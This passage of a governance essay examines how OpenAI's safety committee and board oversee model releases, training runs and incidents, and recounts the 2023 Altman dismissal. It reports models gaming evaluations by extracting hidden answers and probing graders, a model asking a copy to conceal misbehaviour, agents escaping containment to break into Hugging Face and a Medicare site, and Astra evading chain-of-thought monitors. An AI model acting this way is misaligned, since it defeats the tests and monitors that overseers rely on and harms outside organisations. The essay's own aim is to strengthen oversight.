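Evaluators also rely on employees who will talk to them frankly. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He also said that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. The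 Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reported both men's statements.

OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), sides with the researchers and argues that under voluntary arrangements a company shares only what it wants to.

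OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether it treated the three fairly. The researchers addressed their letter to the SSC, among others, and its members are better placed to judge because they can ask for the investigation file. They should read it themselves, because a summary from the leaders who made the decision would repeat the problem the committee is meant to solve.

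The researchers also feared that the dismissals had discouraged their former colleagues from speaking freely, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The dismissals could have this effect even if OpenAI is right about the facts, because employees who do not know what the three did wrong cannot be sure what is safe to tell METR. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty with written rules on what staff may share with an evaluator. It could also promise to notify the SSC before dismissing anyone who briefs evaluators or the committee. Managers who suspected a leak could still suspend the person's access at once.

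Protected whistleblowing is for cases where the other channels have failed or an employee does not trust them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for certain reports. Such a channel costs little to set up, but someone has to investigate each report, and some will be personal grievances. Anonymous reports can also be hard to follow up, because the investigator may not be able to ask the writer what they meant.

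The law's quarterly reports to directors could also arrive too late. If an employee reports on 2 July that models are escaping from a test environment, the directors need to hear that day. The channel should send urgent reports straight to the chair of the safety committee. But employees won't use the channel if they expect to be identified and dismissed, so a quarter with no reports is weak evidence that all is well.

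### What an expert sees in a single number

An accurate report can still mislead the board. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how this can happen and why a safety director's expertise is useful.

METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not how long the model can run on its own.

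The evaluators gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. They then fitted a curve to the results. In simplified form, it is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half.

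GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests used to grade it. METR's estimate depended on how it scored these attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
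|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the test's reliable range |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. It succeeds three times without cheating, fails three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if evaluators exclude the attempts that involved cheating. Depending on how cheating is scored, the same ten attempts could therefore put the model's time horizon below, above or exactly at 16 hours.

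Suppose management tells the board only that GPT-5.6 Sol has a time horizon of 11.3 hours. That would be true, and it follows METR's usual method. A director without technical knowledge might compare the figure with last year's and ask nothing more. An expert would first ask how the evaluators treated cheating and what results the other methods gave.

Next, the expert would ask for the confidence intervals. When METR left out the cheating, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The 71-hour estimate is therefore very imprecise, with an interval from about a third of a working week to more than five years of full-time work. The figure of over 270 hours is also far beyond the longest tasks in the test, and METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust.

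The director would then ask what else supported the conclusion that the model was acceptably safe. METR did not think GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research or had reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That reasoning may well be sound, but the director should ask to see the scores and ask whether the release decision would change if the true horizon were 71 hours.

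Finally, a safety director would want to know about the cheating itself, because a model that breaks the rules of a test to get a better score may do the same elsewhere. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Within weeks of METR's evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get information they needed for a task. A board given only the 11.3-hour figure would not have learned about this kind of behaviour.

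METR found it somewhat reassuring that the bad behaviour was so easy to see, because OpenAI's monitoring would probably catch worse behaviour too. It would be more worried if later models showed much less of it, since they might have learned to avoid detection. If a future report says cheating has almost disappeared, a safety director should ask how the testers know the model isn't just hiding it better. METR says ordinary pre-release tests cannot establish this, and that evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

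## Reviewing model releases, training runs and incidents

Good information is of little use to safety directors who cannot act on it in time. Their powers over a dangerous model depend partly on the developer's safety framework. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) also has powers under agreements with two states.

### Who tests, who recommends and who decides

OpenAI's main rules are in its *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025. Technical staff test a new model and its safeguards, and the Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do. The framework lets the company's leaders approve or reject that recommendation, while the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees their decisions. Management therefore decides on a release unless the committee steps in.

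The committee should see more than the final recommendation. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) promises the committee regular technical assessments of current and future models, as well as reports on how models behave after release.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was replacing the framework because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. Three months later, OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version. Its post of 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), describes its current practice. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before it goes to customers. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, under the SSC's oversight. The word "may" leaves unclear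 which decisions the SSC sees, and the new framework should list them.

OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. Under this document, the directors of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland, oversee large-scale risks for European purposes. The document does not name these directors or indicate whether any of them understands AI safety. Managers must show the SSC material changes to the document, but the committee has no other role under it. The document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI approves deployments.

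Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says the two work together, and that the Preparedness Framework covers practices beyond what the law requires. For a safety director, the important difference is that the Preparedness Framework applies to models OpenAI uses internally, while the newer document mostly covers released models.

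Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also left release decisions to management. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated officer decided whether a model was safe enough to deploy. Before deploying it, they had to send their decision and the evidence to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils approved the company's response when a model came close to a dangerous capability. Both companies revise these documents, so the current versions may divide the work differently. Anthropic's 2024 rule was clearer than OpenAI's current description because it specified what the directors would receive and when.

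### What the SSC can do about a release

People describe the SSC's power over releases with different verbs, and only some of the descriptions bind OpenAI.

| Where the description comes from | What the committee can do | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework | Oversee management's decisions, which the board may reverse | Company policy |
| OpenAI's announcement of September 2024 | Delay a release, along with the full board, until someone has dealt with the safety concerns | Public statement |
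| Kolter's interview with O'Brien | "Request delays" until certain safeguards are in place | The chair's own description |
| Memorandum with California, October 2025 | Require safeguards, up to halting a release | Signed agreement that a court can enforce |

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is the text to rely on for the power of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to order a halt. Disputes under it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and it ends only if both sides agree in writing. WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* reprints Delaware's statement, which describes the same power and calls the SSC a "critical decision maker". Kolter's softer word, "request", does not mean that managers may refuse, since a chair who can order a halt will usually ask for one first.

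Kolter's committee may not always have the final say, because it belongs to the nonprofit's board, which could presumably change its members or powers. California gets advance notice of a material change to those powers but cannot veto it. The state would have time to object or go to court, and the committee would depend on it to do so.

The memorandum also does not specify what happens if the committee takes no action. It calls for a contract giving the SSC an "effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security, in line with the practice before the restructuring. If the committee voted on each major release under that practice, a model has to wait for its vote, but if it intervened only when it had concerns, a model can be released while the directors are still reviewing it. OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell which arrangement applies.

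It is also unclear whether the SSC can pause a training run. The committee oversees safety in both the development and the deployment of models, but the memorandum mentions halting only releases. A committee that can require safeguards could presumably require managers to pause a run until the safeguards were ready. OpenAI should put this in writing to avoid an argument about the committee's powers while a run is going wrong.

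### The record from o1 to GPT-6.1 Astra

Very little is public about how the committee has used these powers.

| Model | What happened | Who reportedly decided | The SSC's reported part |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, September 2024 | Released | Not stated | Reviewed the criteria for launch and the test results |
| Unnamed models, by May 2026 | Delays | The SSC formally asked for a delay twice | Also caused delays by asking for more data |
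| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Released after partial pauses | "OpenAI", with no person or body named | None |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Held back | "OpenAI", after its researchers raised concerns | None |

The o1 review is weaker evidence of independent oversight than it looks, because the committee that reviewed the model probably still included Altman and his staff. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, four days before it announced the new committee, which excluded them.

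For the two years between o1 and Astra, the best evidence is Kolter's testimony about delays, which did not identify the models. Not For Private Gain notes, for example, that there is no public information on whether the SSC reviewed GPT-5.3-Codex, whose release some critics believe broke California's AI safety law.

OpenAI released Astra four weeks after a warning about its cyber capabilities. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its framework, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company also planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test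 the model before release.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still believed its safeguards were good enough, and it released Astra two days later with tighter limits on who could use the most advanced cyber capabilities.

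Neither that announcement nor the release-day summary, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), mentions the SSC. If the committee reviewed Astra, Kolter was probably its only AI researcher at the time, because Christiano did not publish his statement on joining until 9 September.

Later that month, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reported that the company's researchers had voiced safety concerns. It quoted OpenAI's head of safety systems on the decision but did not mention the directors. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, called the delay a good decision in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*. She added that AI companies were improvising because there was no settled science of developing these systems safely.

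This silence does not mean that the SSC did nothing. In November 2025, Kolter refused to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later, he testified about the two formal requests. The committee may also have pressed for the Astra pauses, but nobody outside OpenAI has enough evidence to credit it with them.

### Judging the evidence for Astra

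OpenAI's published test results for Astra show what a safety director could add to a release review. OpenAI tested the model with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden cyber requests in one set of these tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is a big improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had the same independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

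1 − 0.915^n

At a 91.5% success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one failure would be 59% over ten independent attempts and 93% over 30. The real risk is lower, since repeated attempts are not independent and OpenAI also uses separate systems to detect misuse. But the 91.5% figure is not enough to justify a release. The director should ask how well all the safeguards together perform against someone who keeps trying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests against attackers who adapt over many attempts, but OpenAI ran those tests on the model without the separate misuse-detection systems.

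OpenAI also gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra very hard hacking tasks to see whether they would try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards it has in normal use, did so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

How reassuring this is depends on the number of tests, which the announcement does not give. By a statistical rule of thumb, something that never happens in *n* independent tests could still have a true rate as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. After 100 clean tests, for example, Astra's rate could be as high as about 3%. In the Hugging Face incident, where OpenAI had roughly 1,200 agents running, 3% would be 36 agents.

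The director would also want to know whether Astra had learned to recognise this kind of test. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's account of how the test related to the model's training. It also warned that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings. Directors need caveats like these before a release.

Meanwhile, one of the main safeguards had become weaker. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. According to OpenAI, Astra's chain of thought was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to reveal incriminating information, and Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI published this prominently and argued that Astra was less likely to break safety rules to begin with. This may be a reasonable trade-off, but a committee should have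 asked how much worse the monitoring could get before the company would refuse to release the model.

OpenAI had no published standard that would have answered the question. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already pointed out that the 2025 version did not specify what to do about critical capabilities. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI therefore improvised Astra's safeguards when it needed them. In 2024, the company had promised to define clear criteria for launches and have the SSC approve them.

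### What a release review misses

The most serious incident of 2026, the July attack on Hugging Face, began during testing rather than after a release. About 700 of the 1,200 agents under test took part. They were running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that its developer has since deactivated, according to Fortune (2026). A committee that reviewed models only before release would not have reviewed the unreleased model.

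A warning sign appeared on 12 May, ten weeks before OpenAI disclosed the incident, when agents that were supposed to work separately began exchanging messages. Not For Private Gain reports that a team at the company noticed this in May but did not understand its significance. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

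The monitoring that might have caught the agents was not running. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI believes the safeguards already in its products would have prevented the incident. If so, its products were better protected than its researchers' tests. A director could have found this gap by asking which uses of the strongest models were not monitored.

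The SSC therefore needs to review some work much earlier. Before a large training run, managers can explain to the committee how they will isolate and monitor the model, how often they will test it during training, and which results would make them stop, although nobody can yet say how dangerous the finished model will be. Before a test that removes a model's safeguards, they should explain what will contain the model if it is more capable than they expect.

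The committee should not approve every training run, for the same reason it should not approve every product launch. It could vote on the largest planned run and any run that relies on a new containment method, and leave the rest to managers.

In late September, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The guidelines refer to safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. Engineers use them in aviation and nuclear power. The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that OpenAI regards a rigorous safety case as an aspiration for now. The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment.

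### Stopping and restarting training

OpenAI stopped some of its work several times in the summer and autumn of 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused work in which models could run code or use the internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. It also stopped some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements.

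On 20 September an OpenAI model in training bypassed a network restriction and reached the internet. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's November post. ABC News links the halt to a different event, because OpenAI announced the halt the day after disclosing that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. Both events may have contributed.

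OpenAI has not said who ordered these pauses or who decided it was safe to resume. The August restart deserved the committee's attention because, as Not For Private Gain reads the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI should stop developing a model that reaches the critical level. The company restarted the run for future versions of Astra four days before announcing that Astra had reached that level. It had introduced new protections by then, but the framework contained no standard for judging whether they were enough.

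OpenAI can now detect trouble much faster. In the September case, its monitoring flagged the model's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When OpenAI replayed its records of the Hugging Face incident through the new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay result is encouraging, but engineers built the system after that incident, so it should be expected to catch it.

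An alert also doesn't help if the people who receive it decide to carry on. OpenAI's staff received warnings on 27 June and 4 July, before the Hugging Face attack, but as far as is known, nobody outside the teams involved had to agree before the work continued.

### A rule for incidents

OpenAI has an internal plan for safety incidents, which tells staff how to judge an incident's severity and whom to notify. The description in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives no deadlines and does not require anyone to tell the SSC. The unpublished plan may do both. A board that wanted to be sure could adopt a rule like this one:

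| Class | What happened | When the SSC hears | Who may restart the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | A model enters an outside system without permission, or staff cannot stop or contain it | The chair within 4 hours, all members within 24 | The SSC, by a vote |
| Significant | A model gets past a barrier inside the company, reaches the internet against the rules, or runs without required monitoring | All members within 48 hours | An executive outside research and product, after telling the chair |
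| Minor | A safeguard blocks the attempt | In a monthly list | The team's manager |

The time allowed for reporting an incident runs from when an employee first has good reason to suspect one. If it ran only from when the company was certain, a slow investigation would delay the report. Staff who are unsure how to classify an incident should choose the more severe class, and a second significant incident in the same test or training run within 30 days should count as serious.

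Anyone on duty should be able to stop the work without permission. At OpenAI, a central control can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds, according to IT之家. Restarting needs more care because the people running the work may be under pressure to make up lost time.

Under this rule, the messages between agents in May would have been a significant incident, even though nobody understood them, because the agents had got past a barrier meant to keep them apart. The suspicious activity that staff noticed on 27 June would probably have been another. When agents crashed an internal server a week later, the incident would have become serious, and OpenAI would have needed the SSC's vote before resuming its evaluations on 7 July. The directors might have approved the restart, but they would have had an obvious reason to ask whether the repair had fixed the agents' behaviour or only the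 server.

Idle computers are expensive, a long halt can hold up safety research, and part-time directors may be asleep or travelling when a vote is needed. The SSC could therefore let its chair and one other member approve a limited restart, such as a test of the repaired environment, and promise a full vote within 48 hours. As with launches, someone outside the team should classify the incident, so that managers cannot avoid the vote by labelling a serious incident "significant".

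The rule also has to cover contractors. Google, Meta and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations during tests, and ABC News reported that an outside company, Irregular, had been running such tests. Google confirmed its three cases only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. A contract with a testing company should require it to report a suspected escape at once, and the developer's deadlines should run from when the contractor first suspects it.

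### Testing the rule on the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reportedly learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to report it. OpenAI said its models had taken actions the company did not intend, according to ABC News.

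This incident is serious under the rule above because a model entered another organisation's system without permission, although it did little harm. The site held totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. Under a rule based on damage, the incident might have waited for a monthly list. But what the agent found was partly luck, and the same behaviour could have exposed medical records on a different site.

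Under the rule, the SSC's chair would have heard within four hours of the company's first suspicion in August, and the other members within a day. The committee could then have asked whether anyone had told the Australian government. The rule should also set a deadline for telling the government, and 72 hours would be reasonable. With that deadline, the government would have heard between one and five weeks earlier than it did, depending on when in August OpenAI found out.

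OpenAI was reviewing a large number of past agent sessions and may have waited to be sure of the facts before alarming a government. But it could have sent a short preliminary notice and corrected it later. Australian officials needed to check their own systems and could not start until someone told them.

The rule would not have shortened the six to eleven weeks in which OpenAI did not know, because a deadline cannot start until somebody notices. Better monitoring would shorten that period, as would searching old records after any serious incident. When OpenAI discovered in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the SSC could have asked for a search of earlier tests and training runs for similar behaviour, with a date for the results. Such a search depends on complete records that neither employees nor models can alter, which OpenAI's September guidelines recommend keeping.

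Deciding whether to restart would have been harder in August than in July, because the work that led to the access may have ended weeks earlier, leaving nothing to stop. In that case, the committee should ask which current runs have the same weakness and require its permission for those runs to continue.

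## What a director can do when management disagrees

Managers will sometimes refuse a safety director's request, such as to repeat a weak test or to change a release date the director thinks is reckless. The director has about eight options, ranging from asking for more evidence to criticizing the company publicly. OpenAI's directors tried one of the strongest in November 2023, when they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he returned within days.

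### Eight ways to respond

The table assumes that boards and committees decide by simple majority. A company's bylaws may require more votes, and the agreements its directors sign may restrict them further.

| Option | Votes needed | What confidentiality normally allows | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more evidence | None | Any question inside the boardroom | Managers' time and some of their patience |
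| Record an objection in the minutes | None | Other directors can read it, but not the public | Friction with colleagues |
| Hire an outside adviser | A majority of the committee, unless the director already has a budget | Sharing papers with an adviser who agrees to keep them secret | Fees and some delay |
| Delay a release | A majority of the committee | Telling staff about the delay, but not who voted for it | Lost sales and goodwill |
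| Limit an officer's authority | A majority of the board that appoints the officer | Telling staff the new limits, but not always the reasons | Slower decisions, and the officer may leave |
| Dismiss the chief executive | A majority of the board that appoints them | Announcing the decision and the agreed reasons | Possible loss of staff, investors and the directors' own seats |
| Resign | None | Announcing it, without revealing board papers or discussions | The director's vote and access to information |
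| Speak publicly | None | Personal views and public facts | Colleagues' trust, and possibly a lawsuit |

Managers might want to stop METR from examining their models. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, worries that the company will use the dismissals as an excuse to do so, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI says it remains committed to outside evaluators.

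A safety director could start by asking for METR's contract and the reasons for ending it. If the answer is poor, the director can put an objection in the minutes, which would show that the other directors were warned. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could then vote to hire an evaluator itself. If managers refused to let the evaluator in, the committee could delay the next major release until they agreed. The committee needs three of its five votes to act, so Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano would need to persuade one of the three members who also sit on the business's board.

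Limiting an officer's authority makes more sense when the problem is a person rather than a model. If a head of product keeps classifying risky launches as routine, the board can make someone else responsible for classifying launches without dismissing anybody.

A director who resigns can no longer argue their case on the board, so they should probably resign only when staying would mean appearing to endorse something they consider dangerous. A director who believes OpenAI is breaking its agreements with California or Delaware could also go to the attorneys general, who may be able to act without making the dispute public. The director should get independent legal advice first.

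Speaking publicly can put a director's board seat at risk, even when the director reveals no secrets. In October 2023, Helen Toner criticised ChatGPT's launch in a paper she co-wrote. Altman complained that the paper had harmed OpenAI and sought support for removing her from the board, according to Inc.'s *OpenAI Ex-Board Member Speaks–Barely–About Altman Firing*. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist and a director, later testified that he had at one point supported removing her.

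A director who asks too many questions may also risk losing their seat. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a deposition in which Toner described an attempt in April 2023 to remove Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora. Altman told the directors that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large. The concern had some basis, because Quora was an OpenAI customer. But the directors had earlier agreed to disqualify people closely involved with a company training competing frontier models, and Quora was not training any. Toner concluded that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wanted an excuse to remove a director who had become more active.

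### The vote to dismiss Altman

By autumn 2023, OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for the company, while D'Angelo, Toner and Tasha McCauley did not. The board had spent months failing to agree on new directors. OpenAI had considered four AI safety researchers, including Christiano, who joined three years later. Toner testified that Altman stalled and generally proposed people with a background in commercial startups.

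The three outside directors needed an executive's vote to form a majority, and Sutskever provided it. He testified in 2025 that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. When the outside directors asked for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo set to disappear after they read it. He did not send it to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

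The four directors signed Altman's dismissal on 16 November and made it public the next day. In *OpenAI announces leadership transition* (2023), they wrote that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, which had made it harder for them to do their job. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. They removed Brockman from the board but wanted him to stay at the company, and he resigned in protest.

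The announcement gave no example of what Altman had concealed. According to *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023), OpenAI told employees over the weekend that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board, and had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices.

The directors gave fuller reasons later. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, Toner said they had acted on "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (CBS News, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk*, 2026). In McCauley's deposition, a lawyer listed six incidents, and she agreed that each had played a part. They were the three misreported safety reviews, the unannounced launch of ChatGPT, the failure to add a safety expert to the board, and Altman's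 alleged false claim that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board.

Most of these incidents concern safety, although OpenAI told its staff that safety was not the issue. The directors complained that they could not rely on what Altman told them, including about whether anyone had checked that a product was safe. They did not claim that a particular product was dangerous. In SRF's *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, Toner said the board could not do its job without trusting the chief executive. Employees who heard only that safety was not the issue had little reason to side with the board.

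### Five days without enough support

The directors could dismiss Altman without anyone else's permission. Investors had no seats on the board. The directors did not consult the largest investors beforehand, according to Fortune (2023), and they had no duty to.

However, the directors needed the support of people who had no vote to make Altman's dismissal last. Microsoft, which had put $13 billion into OpenAI, announced that it would hire Altman. By Monday, hundreds of employees had signed a letter calling on the directors to resign, and Sutskever signed it too. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* reports that more than 750 people eventually signed and threatened to join Microsoft.

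The directors also lost the executives' support. According to Sutskever, senior managers told them that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. He testified that Toner said it would be consistent. She may have been right, since the nonprofit's purpose is to benefit humanity, not to keep a company alive at any cost, but it was a poor argument to use on people whose cooperation she needed. Sutskever thought that destroying OpenAI at that moment would definitely have been wrong.

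He also testified that the directors discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. He opposed the idea, and the talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Meanwhile, Emmett Shear replaced Murati as interim chief executive. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that Toner later said a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her.

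On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined D'Angelo on a new board. Microsoft got a non-voting observer. In a message that OpenAI published the following week, Altman told staff that the company had not lost a single employee or customer.

After Sutskever changed his mind, the three outside directors could still have outvoted him and refused to reverse their decision, because Altman and Brockman were no longer on the board. But they might then have been in charge of a company with almost no staff. They did win some concessions, since D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman returned without a board seat, and the new board promised an independent review.

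### What the WilmerHale review found

The law firm WilmerHale began the review in December 2023 and finished it in March 2024. The summary OpenAI published contains findings that support each side.

The lawyers found that the old board's public statement had accurately described its decision and reasons. They attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about safety, finances or the pace of development, and found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion". Taylor told reporters the review had also concluded that the directors acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024).

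The criticism of the OpenAI directors who removed Sam Altman was mostly about how they did it. They moved quickly, gave important stakeholders no warning, carried out no full inquiry, and denied Altman a chance to answer their concerns. They expected his removal to ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

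That last finding means only that the directors could have kept Altman, not that they were wrong to dismiss him. Taylor's board went further and expressed full confidence in him, and he regained his seat as a director.

Outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale reached its conclusions, because OpenAI released only the summary. Toner and McCauley complained that the company had not shared the report even internally, according to The Decoder. In an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, summarised in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, Altman said he believed that directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings on the review. A person with direct knowledge of the matter called this a lie.

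With the summary, OpenAI also announced a stricter conflict of interest policy, an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, and a board committee on its mission. The hotline might have given the old board some of its information earlier, but it would not have helped the directors keep the staff's support.

### Why the dismissal failed

One explanation is that the directors handled it badly. Sutskever, who voted with them, testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. His memo suggested people the directors could speak to, but he knew of no discussion about doing so. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. The directors also prepared poorly for the succession, choosing Murati as interim chief executive without telling her why they were dismissing Altman.

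The directors kept their plan secret because Sutskever thought Altman would block the dismissal if he heard about it, and the attempts to remove D'Angelo and Toner made this a reasonable fear. That fear explains why they said little before the vote, but not why they still had no convincing example to give employees three days later.

Another explanation is that no board could have won, because employees had too much money at stake and Microsoft offered them jobs. The best evidence is a text message that Brad Lightcap, then the chief operating officer, wrote while Microsoft was discussing hiring the staff. He estimated that paying employees for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's. Split equally among 750 people, $25 billion is about $33 million each. Individual stakes must have varied widely, but many employees would have had a strong reason to protect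 the company's value. The talks with Microsoft also made their threat to leave more credible, since they might not have had to give up that money.

Money may not have decided the outcome. Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman despite holding about $4 billion in vested shares. He testified that he was not worried about losing the shares and that he changed sides because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed. Employees may have had similar reasons, or may have liked working for Altman. Nobody knows how many would have signed the letter if the board had shown them evidence and introduced a successor they respected.

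Altman's supporters have a simpler explanation, that the directors were wrong about him. The new board's confidence in him after a long review is evidence for this. McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial because Altman had already proposed Taylor as a director, but Sutskever said he knew of no reason to question Taylor's or Summers's independence.

The 2026 trial strengthened the case against Altman, but the jury never had to decide who was telling the truth because Musk had sued too late. Murati testified that Altman had misreported legal advice, and three of the directors who had dismissed him described a wider pattern. Altman testified that he was honest and trustworthy. When Musk's lawyer confronted him with the accusations, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was unaware of them, according to Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon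 Musk left OpenAI*.

Sutskever's stated reason for changing sides was the damage to OpenAI rather than new evidence about Altman, so his regret is not necessarily an admission that the dismissal was unjustified, though it is often taken as one. Toner said on the podcast *Decoder* in November 2026 that she would "of course" vote the same way, and that the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae. WilmerHale found that they did not foresee the upheaval, which is compatible with her account, since they could have expected a painful week without expecting most of the staff to threaten to leave.

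The directors probably had enough evidence to stop trusting Altman, but not enough to persuade anyone outside the boardroom. Staff equity and Microsoft's offer put them in a very difficult position, and poor preparation left them with almost no allies. A better-prepared board might still have lost, though probably not in five days. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management professor at Santa Clara University quoted by MacLellan, thought at the time that the board might have made the right decision but undermined its own goals by carrying it out poorly.

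### Who could dismiss the chief executive now

In 2023, the nonprofit's directors could dismiss Altman themselves. The Group board now makes that decision. Kolter and Christiano are observers on that board, so they could argue for a dismissal but not vote for it.

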